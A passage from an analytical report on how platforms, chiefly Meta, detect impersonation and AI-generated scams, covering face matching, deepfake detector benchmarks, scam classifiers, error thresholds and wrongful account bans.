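An embedding may count as biometric data, which many laws protect more strictly than an ordinary photograph. Meta has reason to be careful with such data. It shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021 after a backlash against automatic photo tagging, and Social Media Today puts the resulting settlements in the billions.

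The rules therefore differ by place. In the countries where it first launched the system, Meta enrolled public figures, notified them and let them opt out. In the EU and the UK, where it launched only in March 2025 after talks with regulators, public figures have to opt in. Requiring opt-in stops Meta from processing people's faces without their agreement, but it leaves anyone who ignores the notification unprotected. Gurley and Allen's interviewees had seen the same problem elsewhere, because training a classifier to recognise a celebrity can require that person's permission, and platforms sometimes wait a long time for an answer while the scams continue.

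Anyone who withdraws can have their embedding deleted, but Meta can no longer use face recognition to look for misuse of their image. For people who stay enrolled, Meta discards each embedding after 12 months and generates a new one from the same photo.

The enrolled person's consent doesn't cover the other faces the system examines. To check whether a suspicious advertisement shows a particular actor, the software may process the face of someone else who never consented. Meta says that this processing is incidental and temporary, and that it doesn't store the data. Extending the system to private individuals would help people who aren't famous enough for Meta to enrol, but it would also mean holding embeddings for many more faces.

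### Detecting AI-generated media

A detector of AI-generated media scores how likely an image, video or recording is to be synthetic. Engineers train it on genuine and generated examples so that it learns the traces generators leave, such as unusual pixel patterns or unnatural movement between frames. These detectors are most useful when a file has no watermark or metadata to reveal its origin.

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing. Detectors tend to do very well on material like their training data and much worse on anything newer.

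*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests nine published detectors, all trained on face manipulations from 2019, on short videos of a single person speaking, a format that suits fake endorsements and political statements. The test set contains 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes made for the study with seven recent video generators, and the detectors are also run on an older set of fakes. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) runs a similar test on twelve image detectors. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) compares twenty detectors on images from ten generators released over four years. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Meta's researchers developed and tested.

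| Study | Older or familiar material | Newer or unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, nine video detectors | AUC 76–94% | AUC 44–70% |
| von Stryk and Keuper, twelve image detectors | AUC mostly 99% or more, as their developers report | AUC 42–62% |
| *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, best of twenty image detectors | accuracy 99.5% | accuracy 76% |
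| Yang and colleagues, Meta's image detector | accuracy 98.6% | accuracy 83.9% |

The video detector that scored highest on the older fakes, at 94%, scored 50% on the new ones. Much of the drop came from old training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators absent from its training data. Retraining it on a second generator made almost no difference, and a third made it worse on average. A platform therefore has to keep collecting new fakes and retraining, without knowing in advance which fakes will help.

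People did no better than the detectors. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and recognised only 52.6% of the new fakes, although they judged 76% of the real clips correctly. The same videos did not always fool both people and software. Volunteers caught only a quarter of one generator's fakes, which several detectors caught relatively easily.

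Laboratory sets also leave out the compression and resizing that platforms apply to uploads, which damage the traces that detectors look for (*Bridging the Gap*, 2025). *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, most of which had spread on social media. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but labeling every image fake would have scored 86%, because most of them were fake. On videos, no commercial tool did better than labeling every video fake.

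General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well in the same test. GPT-5, which had no specific training for this task, reached an AUC of 97% on images and 85% on videos. The tests date from September 2025, and both the models and the fakes have improved since.

Other tests also found that commercial tools do better than free ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of real and fake media from social media and from users of a detection service. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that, on its images, three open-source detectors reached 61–69% accuracy even after retraining, while the best commercial one reached 82%. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) ranked commercial services first, general-purpose models second and open-source detectors last, although it used only 100 deliberately difficult images. Some of the detectors separated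 real from fake well but had badly chosen default thresholds, so customers who didn't adjust them would get poor results.

Meta's detector has been tested on posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Of the posts it flagged, 88.6% were AI-generated, and it flagged 85.3% of all the AI-generated posts in the test. These are the most relevant figures available for a large platform, but they are probably too optimistic for impersonation. The researchers labeled the test posts by looking for AI terms such as "Midjourney" in the text or comments, or by using an earlier model's guess. A post therefore counted as AI-generated mainly when somebody had said it was, and impersonators don't disclose that their posts are AI-generated.

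The detector also has trouble with large, mostly real images in which only a small region is synthetic. A real interview in which only the mouth was altered might cause the same problem. The paper doesn't describe Meta using the detector against impersonation. Meta ran it on posts with more than 500 views, identified accounts that posted AI material excessively, and showed their posts less often to new and occasional users.

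Detectors can also flag genuine photographs as fake. Von Stryk and Keuper ran detectors on about 9,000 ordinary smartphone photos. With thresholds set on older fakes, several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the photos. When the researchers reset the thresholds using modern AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. One suspected cause is that phones now use AI to sharpen and combine exposures, but the study can't confirm this because most of the photos came from phones too old to do so. A low false-alarm rate on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will rarely flag genuine photos.

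Evasion makes detection even less reliable. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, all twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy after researchers made small, deliberate changes to the images. Evasion should be harder outside the laboratory, where a fraudster may not know which detector a platform uses.

Proactive detection is particularly weak for voice. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71% concerned videos of public figures. Another 28.5% concerned audio, but almost all of these tested recordings after the fact, and none addressed detecting a cloned voice during a live call. Phone networks distort the sound that a detector needs, and a warning is useful only if it arrives before the victim pays.

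### Reading for scam patterns

A language model can read a message or an advertisement, including any words in an image, and return a label or score indicating whether it resembles a scam. This addresses the problem more directly than a deepfake detector does, because it looks for an attempt to deceive.

Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,742 messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers. Annotators had sorted the messages into scams, clean messages and uncertain ones. The best model, from OpenAI, labelled 64% of the messages correctly when given no examples. It caught 92% of the scams, but only 66% of the messages it called scams were ones annotators had labelled as scams, and it correctly identified only 58% of the clean messages.

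These results understate what current models can do, and the test was unusually hard. Many of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, and they wouldn't ask about an obvious case. Human annotators labelled 29% of the whole set uncertain. Even so, a platform that acted on the model's classifications alone would have blocked many innocent messages.

A smaller program that the researchers trained for the task labelled 59% of their test messages correctly, close to the larger models' accuracy. On nearly 60,000 messages from a security company, its accuracy was only 39%, while one of the large general models remained about 60% accurate. Large models seem to work better on unfamiliar scams, which matters because fraudsters keep changing their stories.

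Some scams can't be recognised from their wording. "Mum, I've lost my phone, this is my new number" could come from a fraudster or from a child who has lost a phone. Investment fraud often starts with a friendly message that seems to have been sent to the wrong number, and nothing in the conversation is fraudulent until much later.

### Where the link leads

An advertisement can look harmless while the page it links to asks for card details. Platforms therefore also check the page's text and images, the age and ownership of its web address, and any connection with earlier scams. A mismatch between the advertisement and the page, like the misleading link in the fake Ronaldo video, can be strong evidence of a scam. The platform may then reject the advertisement or look more closely at the advertiser.

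According to Gurley and Allen's interviewees, most platforms check only the first page a link leads to, so they miss scams that begin on the second page or in a chat that the first page invites people to join. One interviewee added that platforms don't generally connect an advertising account with the web addresses it uses, or ask companies to prove that they control those addresses.

The page can also change after approval, or it can show reviewers something different from what users see, a practice the industry calls "cloaking". Meta says it has improved its detection of cloaking, Engadget reports, but gave no measure of the improvement. Rechecking the page while the advertisement runs and comparing what different visitors see would help with both problems.

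Adding link checks to other signals doesn't automatically improve detection either. Topcuoglu and colleagues gave their models a safety verdict on each link and found no clear gain, and one model's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%.

### What encryption hides

Face matching, deepfake detection, scam classifiers and page checks work best on advertisements and public posts, which the platform can read. On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the company's servers cannot read messages, so they cannot run these checks on them.

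When a conversation is encrypted, the company can only use information from outside it. It can still see that a new account has contacted hundreds of strangers within an hour, or that the account shares a device with a banned one. It can also compare profile names and pictures if it can see them. But these methods have very little evidence to work with when a fraudster writes to one person at a time from an account with no history.

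Software on the user's phone could check a message after decryption without sending it to the company. Raza recommends this kind of defence and found that researchers have hardly studied it. Such a tool would have to be small enough to run on a phone, and people would have to trust that it sends nothing back to the company.

Unencrypted private messages are easier to scan than encrypted ones, but some of the same difficulties remain. Unlike advertisements, they reach people without a reviewer's approval, and scanning everyone's conversations is much more intrusive than scanning public posts. Outside researchers can't collect private messages, so nobody can independently check how well detection works there.

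None of these signals, in public or in private, can establish on its own that the person shown gave permission. They differ in what else they can establish:

| Signal | Made with AI? | Same face as a real person? | Same operator as another account? | Fraudulent intent? | Usable in encrypted chats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account behaviour | No | No | Yes, if devices or payments match | Suggestive, if linked to banned accounts | Largely |
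| Copied names, pictures and text | No | Only if the picture is a copy | Suggestive, if many accounts share material | Weak, since fans copy too | Profiles only |
| Face matching | No | Yes, for enrolled people | No | No, this needs a second decision | Profile pictures at most |
| AI-media detector | Probably, for familiar generators | No | No | No | No, except on the user's device |
| Language model reading text | No | No | Weak, from shared scripts | Often, but with many false alarms | No, except on the user's device |
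| Linked page | No | No | Suggestive, if accounts share an address | Strong, if the page contradicts the advertisement | No, except on the user's device |

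## Detection errors and the choice of a threshold

A platform that scores accounts and advertisements for signs of impersonation has to choose a threshold score for taking action. A lower threshold catches more impersonators but also flags more honest people. The best threshold depends on how rare impersonators are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How a good classifier can be wrong half the time

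The false positive rate is the share of honest items that a system wrongly flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, but the two can be very different when impersonators are rare.

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 new accounts, or 10,000, belong to impersonators. A classifier with a recall of 90% flags 9,000 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 honest accounts, so only about 48% of its 18,900 flags are correct.

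The same calculation works for any system. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, correct flags make up b × r of all accounts and wrong flags make up (1 − b) × f. Therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
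| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 90%, but precision falls back to about 47% if impersonators also become ten times rarer. Better recall would hardly help, because the classifier in the first row would reach only 50% precision even if it caught every impersonator. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson similarly found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

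AI-media detectors have false positive rates far above 0.1%. When von Stryk and Keuper ran detectors on ordinary smartphone photos, even some of the better false positive rates were close to 11%. At that rate, a detector that checked the profile pictures of the same million accounts would flag 108,900 honest accounts. If it also caught 90% of the impersonators, only about 8% of its flags would be correct, so a platform can't reasonably suspend people on this signal alone.

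The base rate also depends on where the platform looks. Horwitz reports that a 2022 internal Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Low-quality products may be legal, so the share of fraudsters was probably lower. But even if only 20% of new advertisers were fraudsters, the classifier in the first row would flag 180 fraudsters and 8 honest advertisers out of every 1,000, a precision of 96%. The same evidence should therefore make a platform much more suspicious of a new advertiser than of an ordinary new user.

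### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), a paper on automated content moderation, suggests setting the threshold so that automated decisions are at least as precise as those of human reviewers and, within that limit, catch as much as possible. This stops a platform from replacing people with less precise software. But the method treats a wrongly flagged fan page the same as a wrongly flagged business, and a missed prank the same as a missed bank impersonation.

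Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the costs instead. The platform should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that an account is an impersonator, C_FP the cost of acting on an honest account and C_FN the cost of leaving an impersonator alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when:

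(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the platform should act whenever impersonation is more likely than not. If acting on an honest account is four times as harmful as missing an impersonator, the threshold is 80%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because p already reflects it. In the first row of the table, for example, an average flagged account has a p of 48%.

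The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80 of every 100 accounts with a score of 80% are impersonators. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the formula to software that detects malicious edits, and found that a threshold tuned on data gave a lower weighted error than the theoretical one. When a false positive was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a missed malicious edit, the best threshold was so high that the software was no longer useful. A weak classifier may therefore not justify any automatic action when false positives are very harmful.

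### Meta's 95% rule

Meta bans advertisers only when its systems are at least 95% certain that they are committing fraud, according to the internal documents that Horwitz saw. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 gives C_FP = 19 × C_FN, so if the only alternative is to leave the advertiser alone, this threshold minimises costs only when a wrong ban costs 19 times as much as a missed fraudster.

That 19-to-1 ratio is high. If a fraudster would take $10,000 from victims, a wrong ban would have to cost $190,000. The Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg told Rogelberg that Meta sometimes took four to six months to reinstate his account and kept the $11,000 he had spent on advertising. A small law firm would have to lose many clients in that time for its losses to reach $190,000, whereas one Canadian victim lost C$40,000 to a single hijacked account.

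However, a ban prevents less harm than this comparison assumes. A banned fraudster can open a new account, so the ban may interrupt the fraud for only a few days. This lowers the real value of C_FN and raises the best threshold. Honest people may find it harder to come back. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) drew comments from more than 750 people, mostly about losing their own accounts. Some said that Meta had disabled their replacement accounts too, because it forbids people to return after a ban.

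Pruess, an expert quoted in PPC Land's *This is not the sword I'd die on*, doubts that Meta could lower the threshold without blocking honest small businesses. Some have amateurish advertisements that look suspicious, and they cannot contact Meta if it blocks them. This is a good argument for a high threshold today, but Meta could give these businesses a way to appeal. If a missed fraudster costs $5,000 and a wrong ban costs $20,000 because it lasts for months, the best threshold is 80%. If Meta reversed wrong bans within a day and their cost fell to $1,000, the best threshold would be 17%. Faster appeals would help honest advertisers and let Meta ban many more fraudsters.

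### Whose costs count

The calculations so far include everyone's losses. A company that considered only its own finances would get a different answer, because the fraudster's victims bear the losses and the platform keeps the fraudster's advertising payments. C_FN could then be negative, and the company would do best financially by never banning a paying fraudster.

In a November 2024 document, Meta put its revenue from scam advertisements that "present higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or a public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months, while in another document it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. Horwitz reports that, according to the November document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

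Meta also has its own reasons to remove fraudsters. Its *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that scams undermine trust in its advertising, the foundation of the business. That is plausible, but a manager can measure the revenue lost to a ban within weeks, while trust declines slowly and for many reasons.

The company's costs may also affect which victims it protects first. In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on fraudsters posing as celebrities or major brands, partly because these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Impersonators of private people cost the company much less, even if their victims lose just as much.

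The law firm BLB&G's *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026), filed in May, alleges that scammers also drive up ad prices for legitimate businesses by competing for advertising space. If that is true, Meta earns revenue both from the ads scammers buy and from the higher prices other advertisers pay.

### Penalty prices, strikes and a revenue limit

Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete in auctions, and before each one Meta's systems estimate the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster. Since 2024, likely fraudsters who fall below the 95% threshold for a ban have had to pay more to win. Stone said that these "penalty bids" make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

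The fall in revenue suggests that Meta didn't profit from the policy overall. The fall in reports is weaker evidence that the policy worked. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much to celebrate that drop, since Meta's own staff found that the company mishandled most valid reports.

A higher price also deters only fraudsters with thin margins. If an advertiser takes $3 from victims for every $1 it spends on advertisements, it still makes a profit after the price doubles. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the advertisements run by Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but didn't say when.

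The strike limits in Meta's documents, eight for a small advertiser and more than 500 for some large spenders, are also thresholds. EMARKETER's *Meta tightens its protocols to address scam ads* cites a Wall Street Journal report about a 2024 document that allowed up to 32 strikes. The figures may refer to different kinds of advertiser or different periods. Meta replied publicly to the leaked documents as a whole, saying that they "present a selective view" and leave out much of what it has done about scams.

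It is reasonable to allow large advertisers more strikes, because they collect more by mistake. If Meta's systems wrongly flag 1% of honest advertisements, an honest shop that runs 800 of them will collect eight strikes, and an honest retailer that runs 50,000 will collect 500. Limiting the share of an advertiser's advertisements that break the rules would address this better than allowing extra strikes, and would have caught Beijing Tengze however many advertisements it ran.

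Repeated strikes are also weaker evidence than they seem if they have the same cause. If each of eight flags had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But Meta disabled the Indiana lawyer's pages nine times, apparently because of the same mistake about his name each time, so the ninth decision added no evidence against him.

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit covered revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking honest advertisements by mistake. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

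If the team did treat the $135 million as a limit, then even without making any mistakes it could have eliminated less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk. Under a cap like this, the team has to start with the surest cases and stop when the allowance runs out, so the threshold no longer depends on the harm to victims.

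### Several actions, several thresholds

When a score is too low to justify a ban, platforms can use milder actions, such as an identity check, a label or friction (for example, a limit on how many strangers a new account may message). Each action burdens honest people to a different degree and prevents a different share of the harm, so each needs its own threshold.

Suppose that an impersonator whom the platform leaves alone does $1,000 of harm. The other figures in this table are also invented:

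| Action | Cost to an honest account | Harm prevented if the account is an impersonator | Best action when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | $1 | $50 | 2% |
| Label | $5 | $150 | 4% |
| Reduced reach | $25 | $400 | 7% |
| Identity check | $100 | $800 | 16% |
| Suspension | $4,000 | $1,000 | 95% |

The thresholds come from the same formula, applied to the differences in cost and prevented harm between each action and the one above it. Replacing an identity check with a suspension costs an honest account another $3,900 and prevents another $200 of harm, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 3,900 / (3,900 + 200), or about 95%.

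In this example a 95% threshold is right even though a wrong suspension is only four times as bad as a missed impersonator. If the platform had no milder actions available, the threshold for suspension would be 80%. Meta's 95% rule could therefore be sensible if Meta used effective measures against advertisers just below the threshold. Charging them a penalty price is probably not effective enough, at least against very profitable frauds.

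The table may overstate how much harm identity checks prevent. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, where it has to verify advertisers, verification reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. If an identity check prevented only 29% of the harm, it would prevent less than reduced reach does and burden honest users more. The platform should then skip it, and the threshold for suspension would fall to 87%. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business, also found that fraudulent advertisers use AI tools to make fake documents in case Meta checks them.

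Graduated penalties can have large gaps. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only blocks them from broadcasting live, for longer periods after more serious or repeated violations, before it disables them permanently. In the Board's case about threats against a journalist, Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The Board doubted that this penalty deters people who break the rules in ordinary posts, since many users never broadcast live. It suggested making an account read-only for a set period instead.

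Milder actions have the disadvantage of being harder to notice. People know when they lose an account, but someone whose posts reach fewer people may never find out that a system flagged them. They can't correct a mistake they don't know about, so the small harm from each mistake may add up over months.

### Who suffers from wrong suspensions

In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts, which had nearly a million followers and which she used for her English-teaching business. Meta said she had broken its rules on fraud and deception, and a week after she appealed, it told her the decision was final. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her case from a New York Times investigation and reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review.

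Hacking victims can lose their accounts because of what the hackers do. After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. Blocking a hijacked account can be correct, as it would have been for the Canadian recruiter, but it is a mistake to treat the owner as the offender.

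Behaviour-based detection can also misfire. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that administrators couldn't get back into the account for several more hours. Bursts of activity can help identify fake networks, but real protest movements also produce them on their busiest days.

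Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools made all five of the bans the Times asked about. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how many honest people lose their accounts, and Meta hasn't separated wrong bans from other errors. Cheaper reviews may also lead Meta to make more decisions. If it made 15% more decisions with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes would stay about the same.

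By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites. If the model reviewing an appeal makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model that issued the ban, it is likely to uphold a mistaken ban. A second reviewer with different information, or a person who can ask questions, would be more likely to notice the error.

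A few people, such as the Indiana lawyer, suffer the same mistake repeatedly, and an average like Meta's published rate of mistaken removals can hide this.

The evidence on whether errors affect some groups more than others is much weaker. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that suspensions on Instagram and Facebook often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. These reports don't establish an error rate, since some groups may break particular rules more often and journalists may hear about some cases more than others. Measuring unequal treatment would require sampling honest accounts from different groups and comparing how often Meta's systems flag them. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know which accounts the systems flagged.

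A dispute during Brazil's 2026 election shows how hard it is to settle such claims from outside the company. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which made Meta's explanation less convincing.

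In the Brazilian case, Lula's campaign also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". Nobody has shown that Meta's moderation systems relied on such translations. If a classifier did read translated text, speakers of some languages would face translation errors as well as the classifier's own. This would be especially harmful when a small difference in wording separates a parody from a real claim.

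Some users also get better protection from mistakes than others. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, whereas Hanson got one appeal. Quick review makes sense for a candidate, since even a day's suspension before a vote could do serious harm. But it shows that Meta can provide quick human review when it considers a mistake harmful enough.

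### Errors and delay in reactive systems

Reactive systems make the same two kinds of mistake, but people can cause them deliberately, as the Vietnamese network did for political reasons. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) describes fraudsters who file false copyright complaints against Instagram accounts and then ask the owners for money to withdraw them. These fraudsters choose their victims, whereas a classifier's false positives are usually accidents. However, real impersonation is probably much more common among reported items than among new accounts in general, so the base-rate problem is less severe for reactive systems.

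Reactive systems also lose time, and precision and recall don't capture that. Suppose that an advertisement attracts viewers at a steady rate for L hours, and that a system removes a share r of such advertisements after d hours. The share of views it prevents is:

r × (1 − d / L)

If scam advertisements run for ten hours each, a proactive system that catches half of them before they start prevents 50% of the views. A reactive system that removes every one after eight hours prevents only 20%, and one that takes a day prevents none, although its recall is 100%. The reactive system does better against fake profiles that would otherwise stay up for 100 days. If it removes every such profile after five days, it prevents 95% of the harm, compared with 50% for the proactive system.

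Some people can shorten the delay because they know employees at the platform. In the Oversight Board's case, two of the account's posts showed a target over the journalist's face. Meta removed them only after employees she knew had escalated her complaints twice. The Board pointed out that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

Proactive detection can be slow too if a person has to confirm each flag. Meta gave special protection, known internally as "mistake prevention", to advertisements from its largest Chinese agency partners. When its software flagged one of them, Meta kept showing it until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the extra time "is adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". In a sample of 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of violating advertisements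 in one month, more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. Meta told Reuters that the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

Pausing a flagged advertisement during the review would shift the losses from the delay from fraud victims to honest advertisers. If a pause cost an honest advertiser $100 in lost sales and a fraudulent advertisement did $1,000 of harm during the same period, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud exceeded 9%. Meta's software often shuts down flagged advertisements immediately when the advertiser doesn't work with one of these agencies.

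## What generative AI changes for each approach

The harm a fake does before a platform removes it depends on how much it costs to make and how soon someone notices it. Generative AI affects both by making accounts and content cheaper to produce, making fabricated media more convincing, letting fraudsters make every copy different, and holding conversations in languages they don't speak. Each change affects user reports and automated detection to a different degree.

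### Cheaper accounts and content

A fake account is profitable only if it stays up long enough to earn back what it cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $20 to make and earns $2 an hour from victims. It breaks even after 10 hours, so a platform that always removes accounts sooner makes the fraud unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the account breaks even after 30 minutes, and removing it after eight hours leaves the fraudster with a $15 profit instead of a $4 loss.

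Reports will rarely lead to a removal within 30 minutes. Blocking accounts at creation works better because the fraudster also pays for the accounts that never earn anything. If an account costs c to make and earns e an hour, and the platform blocks a share q of fakes at creation, each survivor has to stay up for this many hours to break even:

c / (e × (1 − q))

If the platform blocks 95% of the $1 accounts, the fraudster has to make 20 for each one that survives. Each surviving account effectively costs $20 again and needs 10 hours to break even.

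AI may not cut the whole cost, however, because a fraudster still needs phone numbers, devices and payment cards. If these made up $15 of the original $20 and AI cut the other $5 to $1, the account would cost $16 and break even after eight hours. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) similarly argues that AI hasn't automated fraud from end to end. Fraudsters still have to set up convincing businesses that can accept payments, move the money without alarming the victim, and launder it.

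Practitioners also describe falling costs. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts from 15 countries. Each workshop covered one field (child safety, elections, harassment, scams or violent extremism), and participants discussed how attackers use generative AI and what they expected to change in the next year or two. One harassment expert said that using generative AI was now much cheaper than renting a troll farm, and a scam expert said that fraud took less skill than before.

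The study collected experienced people's observations and did not measure how far costs fell. It had only one group per field, most of its authors work for Google, and the participants met in Google's offices. Their comments also predate the tools of 2026.

In a filing under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily users rose from about 4% to 5%. Cheaper accounts could explain this, but so could one wave of crude automated sign-ups. Better detection might explain the extra removals but not the rise in remaining fakes. The percentages are rounded, so the real change may be small.

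Because generative AI makes content easy to produce, fraudsters can also begin with posts that look harmless. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that had filled Facebook groups with AI-generated images, celebrity bait, and emotional religious or political posts. The fraudsters told people who responded that they had won a prize, then that they had to pay a fee to receive it. Users often took the original posts for ordinary junk, so they may never have reported them. Meta could identify the network without user reports because a few devices connected to a disproportionate number of accounts with stated locations in many countries.

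Generative AI also lengthens the queues of user reports by making content easier to produce. A child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues that the number of reports and the amount of material to assess sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year, while resources stagnated. If reports of impersonation grew as fast, more of them would probably go unread, as the Scottish councillor's did.

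Generative AI also makes private people worthwhile targets, because a fake that costs almost nothing to make is worth making even if its subject isn't famous. Another child safety expert said that one photo or video online was now enough to make somebody a victim, and expected a platform to respond faster for Taylor Swift than for anyone else. Face matching has a similar bias because it covers only enrolled people.

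### More convincing media

More convincing fakes make reports from strangers less effective at catching impersonation. Suppose that one viewer in 500 notices and reports a crude fake, and that viewers act independently. The first report then comes on average at the 500th view. If a better fake reduces the share to one viewer in 5,000, the first report comes on average at the 5,000th view, and the chance that nobody has reported the fake after 1,000 views rises from 14% to 82%.

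These shares are invented, and the example assumes that the platform acts on every report. If it acted on only 29% of valid reports, as Meta did in BEUC's test, the crude fake would get about 1,700 views on average before a successful report, and the better one about 17,000.

The two models can be combined. Suppose that a fake account gets 200 views an hour, earns $2 an hour as before, and disappears as soon as someone reports it. The first report comes after an average of 2.5 hours if one viewer in 500 reports the account, and after 25 hours if one in 5,000 does. The fraudster's average result is then:

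| Cost of the account | One viewer in 500 reports | One viewer in 5,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | loses $15 | gains $30 |
| $1 | gains $4 | gains $49 |

In this example, either change alone is enough to make a fraud profitable that immediate action on reports used to defeat.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising AI media. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers recognised barely half of the new fake videos. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) cites a larger 2025 study, an online game in which more than 12,500 people judged single images about 287,000 times and were right 62% of the time.

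Elmas's own study tested whether people do better together, using r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether images, videos and recordings are real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot uses the comments to score how strongly the community suspects AI, and asks the submitter for the answer. Between May 2025 and April 2026, 285 challenges had both a score and a confirmed answer. The community judged 72.3% of them correctly.

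Members were more likely to mistake a real item for AI than to miss an AI item. They misjudged 55 of the 166 real items (33%) and 24 of the 119 AI items (20%). The odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Members also seemed to get better at recognising AI items, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly, although the paper's introduction describes a decline.

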